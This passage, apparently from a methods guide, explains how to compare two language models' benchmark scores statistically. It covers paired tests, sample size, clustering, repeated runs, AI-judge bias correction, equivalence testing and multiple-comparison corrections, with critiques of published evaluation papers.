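This is stricter than p < 0.05 because it requires a z of at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, or a p-value of at most about 0.005. For one pair, q adds no information to the p-value, but it is easier to interpret as a shortage of items. For the 200 notes, N* is 407 and q is 0.49. If B's real lead were exactly the observed 0.0475, a new set of 200 notes would give a significant result only about half the time.

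The HellaSwag comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B is almost the same case, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 on either side of 0.05. The verdict depends on the choice of statistical test because the data are far from decisive. N* is 20,255, about twice the 10,042 questions in the benchmark.

Kotawala compared five open models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which makes 40 pairs. Eleven pairs were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 percentage points or less, four of the ten with gaps of 2 to 5 points, and none with larger gaps. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighboring pairs among the top ten models were unresolved. One of these four had a p-value of 0.007, so a pair can be unresolved even when its difference is statistically significant.

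MMLU-Pro's questions come from 14 subjects, with about 859 in each. The median correlation between paired differences within a subject was only 0.001, but with groups this large, that gives a design effect of nearly 2. After adjusting for clustering, Kotawala found that six of the nine pairs were unresolved. The table shows four of the nine pairs.

| Ranks compared | Gap, in points | Items needed if independent | Design effect | Items needed with clustering |
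|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1,697 | 1.37 | 2,327 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 34,092 | 1.19 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 433 | 31.5 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 5,787 | 6.74 | 39,009 |

The largest gap's z falls the most, from 14.6 to about 2.6, because the fourth-ranked model's lead is concentrated in particular subjects. The lower value is below 2.80 but still significant at the 5% level.

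The adjustment is appropriate if the 14 subjects are a sample of everything users might ask about, because the lead could easily be smaller on another 14. If an evaluator cares only about these 14, the choice of subjects is not a matter of chance, and the adjustment makes the evidence look too weak. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity analysis, and the number of unresolved pairs does change with the grouping. It is five when each subject is split in half and nine when items are grouped by difficulty. Grouping by difficulty is hard to justify as a model of sampling, since it uses the scores of the same ten models.

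N* is also only as reliable as the observed gap. For the notes, a real lead of 0.095, the top of the 95% interval, would require about 100 notes, and the number required grows without limit as the lead approaches zero. An evaluator planning a test should therefore calculate N* from the smallest difference that matters, not the difference seen in a pilot. When Kotawala drew N* questions at random for three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, 80% to 83% of the samples gave a significant result. With 20% fewer questions, 69% to 72% did.

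The evaluator must also fix the number of notes in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding notes and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will find too many false differences. Some tests allow stopping at any time, but on MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of items Kotawala's comparisons required.

An online power calculator can introduce another error by making the required number of items too small. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their right answers, the paired formula gives 1,028 items. A common shortcut takes the number from a calculator for separate groups and multiplies it by 1 − 0.30. Kotawala reports that a textbook formula, the program G*Power and R's pwr package all give 736. The shortcut reduces this to 515, about half the correct number.

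The figure of 736 accounts for chance variation in only one model's accuracy, but a difference contains variation from both. Comparing two separately tested models requires about 1,468 items for each, and multiplying that by 0.70 gives the right answer. R's function for two proportions appears to use the two-group formula, so it should return about 1,470 here, not 736. The safest method is to use the variance of the paired differences instead of the shortcut. Miller's formula does this, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired.

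### Chance in the models' answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed on an item in one run and fail in the next. Suppose model A succeeds on an item 10% of the time and model B 20% of the time. If each model runs once, the probability that both fail is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that both succeed is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. They therefore tie 74% of the time, although B is twice as likely to succeed.

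When each model is run ten times on an item and scored by its average, A and B tie only 21% of the time. B wins 62% of the time and A 16%, compared with 18% and 8% with a single run. The expected difference in averages is 0.10 in both cases. A win-tie-loss count therefore depends on the number of runs, so the evaluator should fix that number along with the definition of a tie.

Ten runs on 200 notes still cover only 200 notes. The variance of the average difference over n items and K runs is

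(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n,

where the *data variance* comes from which items are in the test and the *prediction variance* from chance in both models' answers. More runs reduce only the prediction variance. In the terms NIST uses, they can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but not an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Suppose prediction variance makes up 60% of the variance of the differences on the notes, a share that can't be measured with only one run per note. Averaging ten runs per note would reduce the total variance to 0.40 + 0.06 = 46% of its original value. The 200 notes would then be as informative as 435 notes with one run each, but would require 2,000 runs of each model instead of 435.

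Treating repeated runs of an item as independent items is a serious error. In *GYROval*, each model responded 30 times to each of 225 scenarios. The *temperature* was set to 0, which removes most of the randomness, so the 30 responses were nearly always the same. Counting them separately would turn 225 observations into 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated verdicts from an AI judge can also add little evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each answer in a benchmark ten times, and found that the ten ratings held only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

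### How much repeated runs can help

Wang measured both kinds of noise on many public tests and found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise (from chance in the answers) is usually larger than data noise (from the choice of questions). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers per problem, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, averaging many answers reduced the paired standard error from 4 percentage points to 1 or 2, so the lead needed for significance fell from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

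The gain can be even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer. Averaging the results over five consecutive stages of training raised the z-score for the difference from 1.7 to 3.5.

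In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repetition had little randomness to average out.

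The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score, while Wang studied the difference between two models' scores. Pairing removes the variation in item difficulty that the models share, but not the prediction noise, because each model draws its answers independently. In the made-up example below, each model has a data variance of 0.15 and a prediction variance of 0.05, and the models' success rates across items correlate at 0.9.

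| | Data variance | Prediction variance | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 0.15 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Difference between two models | 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03 | 0.10 | 52% |

The sampling temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature may therefore just turn prediction noise into data noise. In an example by Miller, questions have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. At a temperature of 0, every rate becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance across questions rises to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. For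 multiple-choice questions, it is better to use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes prediction noise without repeated runs.

Evaluators can measure both kinds of noise from a pilot with a few runs per item. The prediction variance is the average variance between runs on the same item. The data variance is the variance of the per-item averages minus 1/K of the prediction variance, where K is the number of runs per item. Without that subtraction, random variation between runs is counted as variation between items. In a check with five runs on MATH500, Wang found that omitting the correction led to errors of about 70% in the estimated data variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

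Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. In one of Wang's examples, A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and B has a 61% chance. Enough runs will make that difference significant, but a user who takes the majority answer over many runs will get every question right with either model. In another example, B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while A solves each problem 10% of the time. B has the higher average, but A is better for a user who can check answers automatically and rerun the model until one is correct. The average over runs is the right score for someone who will run the model once per note and use whatever it returns.

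### Noise from prompts and judges

Both models' scores can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the AI judge that grades the answers, and the software that lets a model use tools. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much error these choices add. In an April 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard error was 57% too small on MMLU and 43% too small in a test where AI judges classified responses as safe or unsafe. In simulations of the safety test, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time.

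Adding items doesn't remove the error that comes from using a single judge and prompt. In a simulation based on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, Messing found that intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. As matches were added, the intervals narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average over all the judges and prompts.

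Intervals based only on repeated runs are narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, publishes intervals that reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 neighboring pairs of models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software around the models, the intervals separated none of them. The wider intervals suit someone who wants to know which model would be better on similar tasks with other software, but they are too wide for someone who will use exactly the tested setup.

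A prompt that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between A and B, but one that favors either model does. The evaluator can check whether a prompt favors one model by running both with a few prompts and comparing B's lead under each.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

If new items cost nothing, one run on each of many items is always more precise than several runs on fewer items. Real items cost money, because someone has to find the notes and write down the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per item as

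R* = √( (prediction variance × cost of an item) / (data variance × cost of a run) ).

In the made-up example above, suppose an item costs ten times as much as a run. The best number of runs per item is then about two for measuring one model's score and about six for measuring the difference between two models, where running both models once counts as one run. Zhou and colleagues found that precision changes little near the optimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

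In Messing's safety test, repetition was a poor use of money. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 3% and cost 120 times as much as the original design. Disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest source of noise, at 44% of the total variance, and asking the same judge again doesn't reduce it.

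An evaluator can also give some items more runs than others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it gave narrower intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with the same budget of 1,100 outputs for each. The median reduction was 30.6%. These intervals are for one model's performance, so the reduction in a paired comparison could differ.

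## Writing the report and checking a published one

Most papers that introduce AI benchmarks leave out the statistics a reader would need to judge a lead like B's. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers came from a screening of 46,114 articles published in six major venues between 2018 and 2024, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so the figure may be different today. The review also doesn't show how many of the 16% chose a suitable test.

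### The minimum report

A reader can check a comparison if the report gives the following, in this order:

1. the independent unit and the number of items, such as 200 notes from 40 clinics
2. the scoring rule, including the score for an item with nothing to find
3. the share of items on which each model scored zero
4. the win-tie-loss count, with the ties split into joint failures, equal partial scores and joint successes
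5. each model's item average and pooled score
6. one test, chosen before anyone saw the scores, and its treatment of zero differences
7. one paired effect size with an interval
8. the number of runs per item

Suppose the 200 notes are independent, neither model reported a wrong fact, and the evaluator planned a t-test as the main analysis and a sign test as a secondary one. The report could then read:

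> We ran models A and B once each on the same 200 notes. Every note contains two facts, and a model's score is the share of them that it found. Neither model reported a wrong fact. A scored zero on 68% of the notes and B on 61.5%. B scored higher on 34 notes and lower on 16. The other 150 were ties, with both models finding no facts on 110, one on 15 and two on 25. The average score was 0.2475 for A and 0.295 for B. Pooling the facts across notes gives the same scores, because every note contains two. B's lead was 0.0475, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.095. Our main test, a paired t-test that keeps ties as differences of zero, gave p = 0.051. There is fairly good evidence that B wins more often when the models differ (exact sign test without the ties, p = 0.015), and weaker evidence that B finds more facts per note. With one run each, we can't say how much either model's answers vary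 between runs.

A report can be as short as the single line printed by Chandrahas's Python library, which gives the difference, its interval, the name of the test, the p-value and the number of items. That is enough for a table of results, but for the notes it would omit that three-quarters of the 200 items were ties.

Some recent medical papers do several of these things well. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares its best model with competing models on 1,664 questions. For each comparison, it gives the number of questions that only the best model answered correctly and the number that only the competitor did. A reader can recompute the p-values from those two counts. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) spells out an awkward scoring case. A system that wrongly reports that a patient never had a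 treatment gets zero for the whole item, whatever else it lists. The paper also averages ten runs per question and resamples whole patients, because questions about one patient are related. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) counts wins, ties and losses by clinical case next to its Wilcoxon tests. (A "win" there means beating the average score of several physicians on a case, which is not the same as beating a typical physician.)

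*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a comparison of ways to label training data for software security, gives win and tie rates only for comparisons that were not significant. Readers need these rates just as much for significant comparisons, because a small p-value can come from many narrow wins or a few large ones.

A report is also easier to check if the evaluator publishes every model's score on every item, under a shared item number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had outcomes for 5,000 problems under each of two conditions, but did not record which outcomes belonged to the same problem. It therefore had to compare three run averages, and it acknowledges that a paired test on the 5,000 problems would have been stronger.

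### Showing that two models are equally good

B's p-value of 0.051 does not show that the models are equally good, because the data are also consistent with a lead of 0.095. A p-value can be large because the test used too few items. For example, a sign test on five notes cannot find a difference even if one model does better on all five.

To show equality, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*, which starts by assuming that the models differ. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual version, called *two one-sided tests*. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the real difference is at least that large in either direction, and the data must rule this out.

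Suppose a user of the notes doesn't care about differences below 0.05. The two tests are then

- against a real difference of −0.05 or lower: t = (0.0475 + 0.05) / 0.0242 = 4.03, p < 0.001
- against a real difference of +0.05 or higher: t = (0.0475 − 0.05) / 0.0242 = −0.10, p = 0.46.

Both p-values have to be below 0.05, so the larger one decides, and the models fail the test. The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. It leaves out 5% at each end, which matches two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

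0.0475 ± 1.653 × 0.0242 = 0.0075 to 0.0875.

To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but its upper end is well above 0.05. The notes therefore show neither a clear difference in average score nor equivalence. With the same standard error, the models would pass the equivalence test only if the observed lead were at most 0.01, or four facts out of 400.

With a margin of 0.10, the same data would show equivalence. Results often depend on the margin in this way. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI math tutors, compares 15 pairs of conditions. Only three pairs are equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, but all 15 are with a margin of 10. The evaluator should therefore fix the margin in advance and explain why smaller differences don't matter. The translation paper uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about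 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also gives results for 5 and 7 points. The disagreement between raters is the better reason, since 0.2 standard deviations is only a convention.

A narrow pass on an equivalence test warrants some caution. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a 90% interval of 0.002 to 0.229 for the difference between two systems on a 5-point scale. The systems count as equivalent under the paper's margin of 0.25, but would not under a margin of 0.20.

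A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tests models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages under McNemar's test, but by at most 4.8 points. All four still passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, which was based on the tolerance allowed in setting the puzzles' difficulty.

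Equivalence usually takes a lot of items. If two models are exactly equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of showing it is about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the paired differences / margin².

For the notes and a margin of 0.05, this is about 400. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to models shrunk to make them cheaper to run. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance is the share of items on which the models disagree, meaning that exactly one is right. The difficulty of the test affects it only indirectly. With a margin of 2 percentage points, two equal models that disagree on 10% of items need about 2,140 items, and two that disagree on 25% need about 5,350. The requirement rises quickly if the models are not exactly equal. For the notes, a real lead of 0.03 would raise it from 400 to about 1,800, because it would take more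 data to distinguish 0.03 from 0.05.

### Many models, metrics or subsets

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. Four models make six pairs, and if the six tests were independent, equal models would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in 26% of evaluations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equal models on the same 400 questions and found a rate of 19%. The rate was below 26% because pairs that share a model tend to give similar results.

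The *Holm correction* limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests are related. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value may not be lower than the one before it, and 1 is the maximum. The four definitions of a win from the earlier section on ties make a convenient example:

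| What counts as a win | p | Multiply by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 0.015 | 4 | 0.061 |
| Finding at least one fact when the other model finds none | 0.053 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Finding both facts when the other model does not | 0.33 | 2 | 0.65 |
| A lead of a full point | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

An analyst who tried all four definitions therefore has no significant result. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the full number of tests, so it is never more likely than Holm's to find a difference.

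Adjusted p-values often repeat because they can't decrease down the list. In the comparison of nine models by Chandrahas, the three gaps between neighboring models that were not significant all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The evidence for the three was not equally strong, since at least two have that value only because it was carried down from a result earlier in the list.

The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report, and it gets stricter as the number of comparisons grows. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) measures recall on each of 200 papers, much like the notes, and compares 62 combinations of file formats with the best single format. The smallest of the 62 p-values has to be below 0.0008 to count as significant. B's 0.015 would be far from significant among that many comparisons. This is a good reason to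 name one main comparison in advance and describe the rest as exploratory.

Many papers instead use the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. A long list of such results is likely to include some false positives, so the correction suits a search for promising leads better than a claim that one particular model is best.

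With several models on the same items, an evaluator can also fit a single statistical model to all the scores. Mandujano Reyes writes each score as

score = overall average + model effect + subject effect + question effect + noise.

The subject and question effects are *random effects*, meaning that the analysis treats them as draws from a wider population. A formula that combines random effects with fixed ones, such as the model effect, is called a *mixed model*. Like pairing, the question effect removes the difficulty that all the models share.

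Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. The models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. A test of whether the six models differ at all gave a p-value of 0.013 when it ignored which question each answer belonged to, and 0.0005 when it accounted for this. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after either Holm's or Bonferroni's correction. The mixed model supported only two of those three, but its p-value for the third was 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033. This disagreement is trivial, but it would look important in a table that showed only significance stars.

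The first version of the mixed model included an effect for subjects but not for questions. Its standard error for the difference between two AI models was 0.0157, compared with 0.0130 in the full version and 0.0128 in the paired tests. Leaving out the question effect had removed most of the benefit of pairing.

The full version still has a weakness that Mandujano Reyes does not address. It uses the same subject effect for all models, so the effect cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. The formula therefore assumes that a model's real lead is the same in every subject. Kotawala found a pair of models on MMLU-Pro for which this assumption was badly wrong. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new subjects should add a term that lets each model's effect vary by subject, or use clustered standard errors for the differences.

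### What no test can correct

All these methods assume the scores are correct. If the answer key for the notes accepts only one date format, a model that uses another will lose points on every date. Adding more notes would make the measured gap more precise, but it would not better support the conclusion that this model is worse at finding dates.

The scoring rule can affect the result more than the choice of model. The tutoring study scored the same 2,250 dialogues by strict matching and by an AI judge. The judge passed 949 dialogues that strict matching failed and failed 67 that it passed, so the success rate was 39 percentage points higher under the judge.

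Strange scores are often a sign that a benchmark isn't measuring the ability it is meant to measure. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a literal and a figurative translation of an expression. Guessing would give about 50%. One model, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of JAIS, scored 3.8%, so it either failed to answer in the required form or almost always preferred the literal version. When the prompt included six worked examples, eight of the 16 models scored either 50.12% or 50.36%, as they would if they nearly always gave the same letter. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the eight, although it translated the same expressions better than any other model. In a McNemar test, it would come out far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 97%. The difference in scores would be real, but the scores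 probably don't measure which model understands the expressions better.

### Correcting an AI judge

A judge's bias is a special case of this problem, and an evaluator can correct it. The excess false positives that Arawjo found in tests on a judge's raw scores persist even when the judge agrees very closely with people. For 1-to-5 ratings, the false-positive rate returned to normal only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For right-or-wrong judgements, closer agreement did reduce the risk, but the rate was still about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance). Unbiased judges caused no excess false positives in the same simulations.

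The correction, called *prediction-powered inference*, needs human scores for a random subset of the items. In its simplest form, for a paired comparison,

corrected lead = judge's lead on all items + (human lead − judge's lead on the subset).

Suppose an AI judge scores two models' summaries of the 200 notes and gives B a lead of 0.10. People then score both models' summaries of 50 randomly chosen notes. On those 50, B leads by 0.11 according to the judge but by only 0.04 according to the people. The judge's scores exaggerate B's lead by 0.07, so the corrected lead is 0.03. The standard error of the corrected lead has to include the uncertainty in the 0.07, which was estimated from only 50 notes. Subtracting 0.07 and running an ordinary test on the judge's scores for all 200 notes would ignore that uncertainty and give too small a p-value.

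The judge's other 150 scores are still useful, but they don't count as 150 human scores. If N items have judge scores, n of them also have human scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two, the result is about as informative as

n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n/N))

human scores. With n = 50, N = 200 and ρ² = 0.4, this is 71. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored items per model and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The evaluator must choose the items at random, have people score every model's output on them, and tune the judge's prompt on different items.

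Arawjo's demonstration used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average of six AI judges agreed with the human scores at 0.66, a level commonly called "substantial". Even so, a test on the judges' scores gave a p-value of 0.00019, which rose to 0.31 after a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic. When Arawjo repeated this with 300 random choices of essays, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, the expected rate. Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that this error can happen with real judges but doesn't measure how often it does.

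Bias can also hide a real difference. In a second demonstration, with artificial data, scores from a judge that rewarded length showed no benefit from instructions to write plainly (−0.08 points out of 25). The corrected estimate was +1.43, close to the true gain of 1.5.

### Three published comparisons

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, tested how well nine models classify 900 Reddit comments as spreading a false claim, correcting it or doing neither, scored by macro F1 over the three classes. One analysis divides the comments into five parts, or folds, and applies the Wilcoxon test to the five pairs of scores. Even if one model wins in every fold, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625, so no difference could have been significant at the 0.05 level. After Holm's correction for 17 comparisons, every p-value is 1.00.

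Lee and colleagues point out this limit, and their main analysis avoids it. It applies the swap test described earlier for pooled scores to macro F1 on all 900 comments. Seven of the 17 comparisons are significant after correction. Their main finding, that a small model trained for the task beats the best untrained one by 0.123, has an adjusted p-value of 0.002 and looks reliable for these comments. The tables lack an interval for each difference and the number of comments that only one of the two models classified correctly.

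The abstract also states that Llama-3-8B "matches" the much larger Llama-3-70B, which the data don't support. The larger model led by 0.044 overall and was ahead on all three topics. The p-value was 0.014 before correction and 0.128 after it, so the evidence for a difference is inconclusive, but there is no evidence of equality. Working back from the uncorrected p-value gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.015 to 0.074 for the larger model's lead, which does not fit inside a margin of 0.05. The smaller model did score higher on one topic when the labels were more specific, so "size helped less than expected" would have been fair. (The larger model also ran in a compressed form, so size was not the only difference.)

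For translation, R'baiti and colleagues applied Wilcoxon tests, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, to an AI judge's raw 1-to-5 scores. They justified using the judge by its correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. To their credit, they also published the human and AI averages for each of the 19 models, which reveal a possible bias. The judge rated all three commercial models higher than people did, by 0.17 to 0.25 points, and rated 13 of the other 16 lower. People rated Atlas-Chat 27B, an open model, above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.32 to 3.23), while the judge scored Sonnet higher (3.40 to 3.25).

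The judge's scores therefore shifted this comparison by 0.24 points in Sonnet's favor. In the main results for expressions in context, Sonnet led Atlas-Chat by 0.31, so most of that lead could be due to the judge. GPT-4.1 led Atlas-Chat by 0.95, which a bias of this size could not explain. The 0.24 is rough, since people rated only 20 outputs per model.

The 1,801 sentences in context are also not all independent, because up to four use the same expression and a model that misunderstands it may fail on all of them. R'baiti and colleagues found more significant differences on these sentences than on the 423 expressions alone, and suggest that context separates the models better. A simpler explanation is that there are about four times as many items, which would roughly halve the standard errors if the sentences were independent.

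*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five AI models. Human raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A test doesn't have to be very sensitive to detect differences this large. With only 50 independent documents and no ties, a 66% share would give a sign-test p-value of 0.033.

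The table of significance tests is much less informative. It contains only stars from Wilcoxon tests that pool the scores from five data sets, with no differences, p-values or directions. GPT-5.4 has stars for both informativeness and coherence, although people did better on informativeness and GPT-5.4 did better on coherence. Readers have to look elsewhere in the paper to learn that, on the 5-point scale, people scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher on coherence. Pooling also gives the most weight to the data set with the most documents, and it can hide that a model does well on one kind of text and badly on another. Reporting a mean difference and its interval for each data set, instead of a star, would solve both problems.
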